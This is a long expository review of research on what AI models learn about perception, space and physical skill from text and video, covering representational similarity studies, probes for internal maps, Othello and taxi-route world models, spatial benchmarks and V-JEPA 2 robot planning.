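Representational similarity analysis, a method that neuroscientists used first, compares the relations between items, because a model's numbers for "orange" can't be compared directly with what a person sees. Researchers make one table of how different the items in each pair are for people and another for the model, then calculate how well the two tables agree.

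For people, the distances can come from asking how different two colours look. For a model, researchers take the list of numbers inside the network for each colour word and measure how far apart the lists are. A common measure for two lists **a** and **b** is

*d* = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

which is zero when the lists point in the same direction.

This example uses four colours and invented numbers. A full table of distances would have 16 cells, but each colour's distance from itself is zero and each pair appears twice, so only six distances matter.

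| Pair | People (0–10) | Rank | Model (0–1) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Orange and yellow | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Red and yellow | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Yellow and blue | 8 | 4 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Red and blue | 9 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Orange and blue | 10 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |

This model has learned that orange lies between red and yellow, since red and yellow are further apart than either is from orange. It makes two small mistakes in the order of the pairs. Spearman's correlation, which uses the differences between the ranks, is 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35), or about 0.89. Kendall's tau checks, for every possible pair of rows, whether people and the model put them in the same order. They agree on 13 of the 15 and disagree on two, so tau is (13 − 2) / 15, or about 0.73. Both measures run from −1 to 1, but they can give different values for the same data, so we shouldn't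 compare figures from studies that use different measures.

### Early results on colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used this method on BERT and two other text-only models, all far smaller than today's models. To represent human colour perception, they used a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They placed 18 common colour words in it, using the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples. They then put each word into the same 366 simple sentences and recorded the models' internal numbers.

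Distances in BERT's best layer matched the colour space with a Kendall's tau of 0.24. This match is weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest version of BERT scored only 0.08.

Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Counting which words occur near each colour word scored up to 0.17, and fastText, an older method that represents each word with one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23. Evidently the text contained the information, and simple methods could find some of it. Words that often appear in set phrases, such as "Red Army", matched less well, presumably because these phrases have little to do with how anything looks.

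### Six kinds of sensory judgment

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or tastes were. The models received only text descriptions, which gave a computer code for each colour, a frequency for each musical note, and names for tastes and instruments. Each prompt also included three examples of human ratings. The table gives the best model's correlation with people's judgments and, where the researchers measured it, how well one half of the human raters predicted the other half.

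| Judgment | Best model | Correlation with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | Not given |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 | Not given |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | Not given |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | Not given |

The two highest scores look less impressive given the models' inputs. A program that only subtracted one decibel value from another would also do well on loudness. The models' pitch ratings reflected more than numerical distance. People find notes an octave apart especially alike, although one has twice the frequency of the other, and the models' ratings showed the same peak in similarity. When Marjieh and colleagues shifted the frequencies slightly so that they no longer matched any standard note, GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.95, which means it can't have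 been relying on a memorised table of notes.

Marjieh and colleagues also checked whether arithmetic on the colour codes explained the colour result. GPT-4's correlation was 0.79 with colour names such as "amber" in place of codes, and 0.77 with pictures of the colours. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, so its scores may reflect more than text, but the text-only models also scored above 0.6 on colour. GPT-4's advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute that advantage to better training on text.

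### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced all of these models. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked inside four smaller models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They found a recognisable colour wheel and a smooth arc of musical pitches, both clearest in the middle layers and weaker towards the end. The overall arrangement of tastes matched people's judgments, but the distances between particular tastes matched less well. They warn that a human-like arrangement of colours is not evidence of human-like perception.

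Other work compares generations of models. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 all organised word meanings in a more human-like way than GPT-3.5 did. Larger models were generally more human-like, though size explained only about 16% of the variation. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found a similar improvement when models rated how strongly people experience a word through each sense.

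Success at rating words may not carry over to other tasks. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), researchers asked 21 models to list the properties of abstract concepts, a task psychologists had earlier given people. People tend to mention feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. The models' lists consistently differed from people's by a large margin.

### Features of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They had four models rate 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants, using nearly the same instructions. The one important change was to ask how much "human beings" experience something, because the original wording kept producing replies that the model had no body.

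Of the 18 ratings, seven measured qualities not directly related to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience the thing a word names by seeing, touching or smelling it. The other five measured how much people use a part of the body, such as the hands or feet, when they experience it.

Because people's ratings differ, the researchers used the level of agreement between people as the benchmark. They counted a model as human-like on a rating unless they found good evidence that it agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

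| Model | Training data | Other ratings | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text only | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | Text only | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives correlations for individual ratings. For how pleasant a word is, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both reached at least 0.90. For how much people experience something by sight, GPT-3.5 reached only 0.27 and GPT-4 reached 0.76. For use of the feet and legs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.58.

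Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity, treating all the ratings of one type together. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory ratings than for non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor ratings. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, the match was lower by about the same amount for sensory and motor ratings, more than 0.2 in each case. So the finding that movement is hardest to learn from words holds for OpenAI's models but not clearly for Google's.

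Xu and colleagues offer two reasons movement might be harder. People may write less about what their muscles do, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second would set a lasting limit on what a model could learn from text, and we can't tell from the ratings which is right.

### Whether pictures made the difference

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the ratings most closely related to vision, such as how easily a word brings an image to mind. Closeness to vision explained 70% of the variation in that advantage, which suggests that learning from images helped. It explained only 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM.

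However, the newer models differed from the older ones in many ways besides images, and OpenAI and Google have published little about how they trained them. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusion that models still struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its result also suggests that more or better text can produce much of the improvement that seemed to come from images.

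A fairer test compares models that are as alike as possible except that some also learned from images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (2025) did this with a test of sensory contrasts between words. The models trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts, and sometimes did worse. BERT scored highest, at 72%. Images do seem to help when the task is visual. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, came closest to people's fine-grained judgments of colour similarity.

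A model may also have relevant knowledge that it doesn't use when rating words. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human word ratings. Before this training, the model's sensory and motor ratings matched people's with a representational similarity of only 0.19, and its visual ratings correlated slightly negatively with theirs, although it can process images. Training on ratings of other English words raised the similarity to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58 and also improved the model's ratings of movement, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

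The model's original training probably taught it something relevant, because it later improved so much on new words and across languages. But training on similar material in a question-and-answer format barely helped with the ratings. Wu and colleagues had taught the model to do one task much better, and it may not have gained a general grasp of what things feel like.

### Whether language and vision models converge

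In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that models trained on text and models trained on pictures might end up organising the world in the same way, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. They found that as language models and vision models grew, they increasingly agreed on which things were alike, and suggested that all such models were heading towards a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, a company could in principle train on whatever data is cheapest.

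The main measure uses captioned photographs. A vision model processes the photographs, and a language model processes the captions. For each photograph and caption, researchers list the *k* pairs whose photographs the vision model places nearest to that photograph, and the *k* pairs whose captions the language model places nearest to that caption. The pair's score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. If *k* is ten and the lists share three neighbours, the pair scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across all pairs.

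Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 photographs. In such a small collection, two models may both pick a photo of a truck as the nearest neighbour of a car just because there are no other cars. Even so, a typical pair of models scored only 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance, which means they shared on average between one and two neighbours out of ten.

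When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. The score expected by chance was less than one in a million, so the models still had something in common. But with so many close matches available, the vision model's closest matches might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models, by contrast, kept agreeing as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that language and vision models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

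They also found that recent language models had stopped becoming more similar to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied in November that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative. But they too found that language and vision models agree much less than two models of the same type. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) gives more support to convergence, reporting that the structure shared by the two kinds of model reflects subtle distinctions that people make.

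Some of the similarity between networks may come from their shared design rather than from what they learn about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another using a different measure of similarity. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.86, while trained ones scored 0.61. Because the untrained networks had learned nothing, their similarity must have come from their design. Studies of convergence therefore need untrained networks as a baseline.

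Two recent papers seem to contradict each other. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found that no linear transformation, such as a rotation or stretch, can line up existing vision and language representations. They trace this to differences in the data, which bigger models would not remove, and link it to models' mistakes on visual tasks people find easy.

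*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation roughly aligns text-only models with models that can see. It compares only the internal directions that most increase a model's tendency to produce a given word. The researchers took one such direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one region of an image in a model that can see. That model then reported a different object in that region but not elsewhere.

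Both results can be right if the models share mostly the identity of objects and differ mostly in visual detail, which would fit Koepke and colleagues' findings. The rotation experiment is the best evidence that the shared part is useful, since a vision system could act on something another model had learned from text alone.

### Second-hand structure

The main objection is that the model only copies the structure of human perception from human writing. *Language writ large* holds that people can connect words to things because they sense and handle the things, and that language models completely lack this connection. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that researchers still disagree about how much this connection matters for human meaning, so its absence doesn't automatically rule language models out as models of the mind. It recommends testing whether models with this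 connection differ from models without it.

A perfect score for representational similarity can't show that a model matches each colour name to the right colour, because the score depends only on the similarities between colours. If we turned the whole colour wheel by a third, every colour would keep the same distances from the others, but "red" would sit where green had been.

Text can help fix this, because people also write that blood is red and grass is green, and web pages are full of colour codes. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes for 330 colours and asked it to name them. Its groupings scored 0.59 for agreement with those of their human participants, where 1 means identical, while an earlier group of people scored 0.73. A cheap sensor that produced colour codes would let even a text-only model name the colour of a plain patch of paint fairly well. It would help little in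 finding a ripe tomato among leaves, because the system would first have to work out which parts of the image belonged to the tomato.

What a model learns from text about how colours, sounds and other sensations relate to each other should be enough for many jobs that people do with words. A model could suggest which paints go together, replace a missing spice in a recipe, explain why two notes clash, or predict which product description customers will find unpleasant. Blind people also learn a good deal about colour without seeing it, although they have other senses.

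Learning from text alone would not let a model hear that a violin string is flat or notice that a glass is slipping, even if it scored perfectly on Xu and colleagues' motor ratings. They asked how much people use their hands when they experience something, and a model could answer correctly for "glass" without knowing how hard to grip one. To hold on to a slipping glass, a robot has to sense the slip and adjust its grip within a fraction of a second, and a cat does something similar when it catches a struggling mouse.

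## What text alone teaches models about space and physical layout

To set a glass on a table, a robot needs to know where the table is. People often write about where things are, and even passing mentions of places can give clues about geography. For example, someone writing about Versailles is more likely to mention Paris than Vladivostok, which suggests that Versailles is closer to Paris. Researchers have looked for maps inside models trained on text or lists of moves, and have tested whether the models use them.

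### Reading coordinates from a network

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for a map inside a model. They give the model a place name, such as "Caspian Sea", and record its activations, the thousands of numbers the network computes as it processes the name's last token. After doing this for many places, they fit weights that estimate each place's latitude and longitude as weighted sums of its activations. They then test the same weights on places they left out of the fitting.

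If **A** is a table with one row of activations for each place, and **Y** holds the true coordinates, the probe's weights **W** are the ones that minimise

‖**Y** − **AW**‖² + λ‖**W**‖².

The first part adds up the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. Researchers usually report *R*², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the probe explains. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average location.

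Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted probes to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They also probed for dates, using headlines and the names of people and works. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters.

| What the probe estimated | Names | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 39,585 | 0.91 |
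| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 |

New York was the hardest, probably because many of its places were obscure. The smallest Llama-2 model scored only 0.22 there, so larger models may form better maps of individual cities.

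A probe can score well even if the model has no internal map, because the probe might learn the geography from the researchers' data. Suppose a model records only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude and place every French town in the middle of France, which would still earn a high score.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on countries they had left out, one at a time, when fitting it. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.16, which is still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. For New York, leaving out a whole borough raised the error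 from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance, so there is little sign of a street-level map. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result for countries weak evidence, because the model might still record which cross-border region a place belongs to.

Other checks were more reassuring. A more flexible, nonlinear probe raised the world score only from 0.91 to 0.93, so a weighted sum captures nearly everything such a probe can find. Probes fitted without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on that type. Asking the model for the coordinates made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the place name noticeably lowered the scores.

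Like any probe result, this doesn't show that the model uses the map. To test that, researchers have to change the information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this on a small scale. In the smallest model, they found a neuron that tracked release dates, and fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Switching off a neuron that tracked location made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence about one of the continent's oldest cities.

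### Rough maps from newspapers

Much simpler methods can also recover a map from text. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how similar the contexts of 50 large US cities were in articles from three American newspapers. They then placed cities with similar contexts close together on a flat surface. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. Just counting how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other on the web gave a correlation of 0.32.

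Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a blank sheet. The students scored 0.56 on the same measure, only slightly better than the result from the Wall Street Journal text, but they did much better when latitude and longitude were scored separately.

The map in Llama-2 is less surprising given that patterns in which words occur together already contain a rough version of it. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (2022) argues that forming such a map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory. A language model could therefore have a good map of the world without anything like an animal's sense of its own location.

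The figures from the two studies are not comparable because Louwerse and Zwaan's method received no coordinates and so could not tell north from south or east from west, whereas a probe learns the map's orientation and scale from thousands of true coordinates. Llama-2 clearly encodes far more geographic information than counts of 50 city names do. To find out how much the network adds to what word counts already provide, researchers would have to fit the same probes to simple word counts for the same 39,585 places.

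### Learning which way is north

A language model may learn from text that north is the opposite of south without learning which direction either word refers to. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether a few examples could teach a model these directions. Each example was a small text grid of zeros containing a single 1, labelled with the 1's position, such as "northeast". After 20 examples, the model had to label a new grid.

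GPT-3 might have seen labelled grids like these on the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the labels. A person told that east is now called "north" can work out that west must be "south", and a model that has learned how the directions relate should be able to do the same. As a further control, they shuffled the labels at random, which destroyed the relations between them.

| GPT-3's first answer correct | Ordinary labels | Rotated labels | Shuffled labels |
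|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, all directions taught | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Directions left out of the examples | 30% | 29% | 8% |

In the second test, the examples might cover north, east and northeast, and GPT-3 then had to name south, west or southwest. Guessing at random among the eight directions would score 13%. GPT-3's scores were modest, but rotating the grids barely changed them, so it can't have been relying on memorised grids. Four smaller models did little better than chance. GPT-3 seems to have learned from text how directions relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to show it which way they pointed. The same approach might work for a robot, though a camera image is much harder to interpret than a grid with a single 1 in it.

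Researchers later looked for spatial relations inside networks. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that models represent "left", "above" and "in front" as separate internal directions, which they can combine to represent other positions.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) found that models did well on simple factual questions about the compass, but none could reliably answer questions that required using directions in a story about people travelling by various means.

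### Editing the board inside an Othello network

The clearest evidence that a network can build and use a model of a world comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know where all the discs are and who owns them.

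In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares and had to predict the next one, without being given the rules or told there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It could not have memorised the games, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

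A probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that could never arise in a real game, which the network can't have seen in training. So the network was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

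In that experiment, Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe, because linear ones got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could reach 99.6% accuracy if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong quantity. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board, so it probably also used shortcuts that didn't require the full board.

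In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the layout of the board.

The Othello network learned a simple world model from the kind of next-token prediction that LeCun calls a hack. But the world it models has just 64 squares and changes only through the moves the network receives.

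### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can also predict legal moves without modeling much of the world behind them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

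Vafa and colleagues built a harder test from taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained networks on lists of turns, such as "north, northeast, east", that each began with the ride's origin and destination. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network learned from the shortest routes between places, and another from random wandering.

Both networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

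Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of different routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a correct map should allow the same onward journeys after either route. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the second network's routes included streets labeled as running northwest that pointed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so the number of mistakes alone could not explain the result.

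The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a random detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

One network learned to find excellent routes but could not recover from a few wrong turns. Vafa and colleagues saw the same weakness in an Othello network trained on championship games, which failed at once when moves were forced on it. A network trained on random games coped almost perfectly. Similarly, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about where three people were sitting, but it often treated two descriptions differently when they allowed exactly the same seating arrangements.

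### Having a map and losing your place on it

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the taxi network trained on random routes and found an accurate map, although the impossible street map had seemed to show that the taxi networks had no real one. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activations to change the taxi's position to another intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location. They also found what they call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

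Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to how the network tracks the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. When the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can take over. This is often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, but sometimes the network sends the taxi down a street that doesn't exist.

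Researchers tested this by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every turn. The share of valid routes rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position therefore explains some of the failures but not all. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to the network substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped.

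Vafa and colleagues' criticism still holds for the network trained only on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in that network. Evidently it could reproduce shortest routes without much of a map.

This could be a problem for language models, because human writing probably resembles championship games more than random ones. People mostly describe sensible actions and seldom record what happens when someone does something pointless. Kittens and toddlers do many pointless things, and may learn from them how the world responds to actions that nobody would write about. But these experiments don't show that exploration requires a body, since the network trained on random routes learned its map from lists of turns.

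### Spatial reasoning in current models

Recent language models do better than GPT-3 on spatial problems, but people still outperform them. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), models answered questions about scenes described in words. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) used a task that requires visualising objects. *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026) covers a wide range of spatial skills, from perceiving a scene to choosing how to interact with it. The table gives the best language model's score in each paper.

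| Study | Model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* | Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 74% |
| *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning* | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 79% |
| *Show, Don't Tell* | GPT-5.4 | 61% | 88% |

Models have been improving quickly on the visualisation task, where the best score in an earlier study was 36%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and the gaps may now be smaller. All three models in the table learned from images as well as text, so a lack of pictures can't fully explain their mistakes.

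Models have particular trouble working out how a scene would look from another viewpoint. *Show, Don't Tell* identifies this as one of the main obstacles. GPT-5.4 scored 70% on the paper's interaction tasks but only 44% on spatial understanding, while people scored 88% and 86%. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) found the same weakness in several languages. In 69 of 72 cases, scores on questions involving a change of viewpoint were less than half those on the test's lowest level, even with one unreliable yes-or-no task excluded.

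### From a map to a moving body

Anything that moves has to deal with a new viewpoint at every step. The taxi network avoided this problem because its world was unusually easy to navigate. Every turn worked as intended, no street was ever blocked, and nothing changed while the network chose its next move, yet it still lost track of where it was. A robot's wheels slip, people move the chairs, and a child may run across the room while the robot is working out what to do.

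A robot has an advantage over the taxi network because it can look around. The network had to work out its position from its past turns alone, when a street sign would have been enough to correct it. Cameras could do for a robot roughly what Beckmann and colleagues did by strengthening the position signal, but only if the robot can match what it sees to its map, which again requires relating one viewpoint to another.

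*Theory of Space* (2026) tests this ability by having models explore a space and build a map as they go. They must then give the coordinates of the objects they found, list the order in which they would see those objects while turning on the spot, and work out from a new view where they are standing. This is closer to what an animal does than naming the latitude of Paris. But the models answer in words, and nothing moves while they think. A cat chasing a mouse round a sofa has to track its own position and the mouse's as both change, and correct its course while running. The language models in the Animal-AI arena often failed to reach even visible balls, partly because they could not adjust on the way.

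## Building physical skill before language or after it

Developers who want a robot to have both physical skill and language must decide which to train first. They could follow the order in which animals evolved and have the system learn from video and movement before connecting it to language, the approach LeCun favours. Or they could take a model already trained on text and pictures and teach it to move, as many robotics laboratories now do. If a model's knowledge is hollow without physical skill, starting from a language-trained model should help a robot very little.

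### Predicting an encoded scene

LeCun calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent something, such as a patch of video. A JEPA hides part of its input and predicts the embedding of the hidden part, whereas a video generator must produce the pixels.

LeCun thinks predicting pixels is a mistake. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of a keynote he gave in September 2026, explains why with the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. A network that must output a single picture tends to blend the possibilities into a blur.

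Language models avoid this problem by assigning a probability to each possible next token, but nobody can do that for every possible next video frame. Even at 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible colour images has over 470,000 digits.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest test of LeCun's idea that Meta published while he worked there. The model learned from video in four steps:

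1. The training program cut a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hid some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turned the visible blocks into embeddings.
3. A second network, the predictor, received these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimated the embeddings of the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processed the complete clip. The program then adjusted the encoder and predictor to bring the estimates closer to the copy's embeddings.

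If *x* is the clip with blocks missing, *y* is the complete clip and Δ marks the missing positions, the program minimises

‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁,

where *E* is the encoder, *Ē* its slow copy and *P* the predictor. The bars mean that it adds up the absolute differences, and it does so only for the hidden blocks.

The encoder could give every clip the same embedding, which would make prediction perfect but useless. The slow copy helps prevent this because the program never adjusts it directly to make the task easier. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a newer version that replaces the slow copy with a penalty when embeddings bunch together.

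The encoder does better if it leaves out details that no one can predict exactly, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter, and keeps things like the path of a thrown ball. It also does better if it keeps rare events that matter, such as a child running into the room, because once the child is visible, representing the child helps to predict the rest of the clip.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

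Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images, with no text. The model could then fill in missing parts of a scene, but it had no information about the effects of a robot's actions. They therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely, including failures. Each action consisted of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it opened or closed.

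LeCun wants world models like this for planning, as Brown University reports. To plan, V-JEPA 2 needed a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. The system tried out 800 random actions in its predictor and compared each predicted embedding with the embedding of the goal picture. It kept the best candidates, generated new ones close to them, and repeated this ten times. Then the arm made the chosen move, the camera took a new picture, and planning began again. In symbols, the system looked for the actions *a* that minimise

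‖*P*(*a*; *z*) − *z*_goal‖₁,

where *z* is the embedding of the current view.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a controller trained to imitate the movements in over a million robot recordings. Each figure below averages ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, cup | Octo, box |
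|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% | 15% | 70% |
| Pick it up and place it | 80% | 65% | 15% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping one, even though placing an object requires grasping it first, so we shouldn't infer much from the differences between tasks. Octo also represents the language-first approach poorly, because its developers did not start from a large model of images and text. Still, 62 hours is very little time on a robot, and the result suggests that watching video can replace much of the robot experience otherwise needed.

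Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidate actions. In the laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos never picked up and placed an object successfully. This supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels, though Nvidia had not designed that version of Cosmos for controlling robots.

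V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement, which would be a serious handicap for an animal such as a cat. It was also sensitive to the position of the camera, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked. For picking and placing, they supplied two extra pictures of intermediate stages because the system could not plan that far ahead. Long plans are difficult because errors build up when a model makes predictions from its own predictions, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

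Assran and colleagues added language last, by connecting the video encoder to a language model and training the combination to answer questions about videos. The combined model scored 84% on one such test, PerceptionTest, and they report the best results on several tests for a model of its size, about eight billion parameters. An encoder that learned without words can evidently work well with language later, even though V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance at spotting impossible events in IntPhys 2. But the language model had already learned from text, so the researchers were joining two separately trained systems, whereas in animals language grew out of a brain that could already see and move.

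### AMI Labs and its rivals

LeCun left Meta to pursue this approach at AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. It also reports that May 2026 papers from LeCun's circle supported the idea of predicting embeddings but found that current models are brittle.

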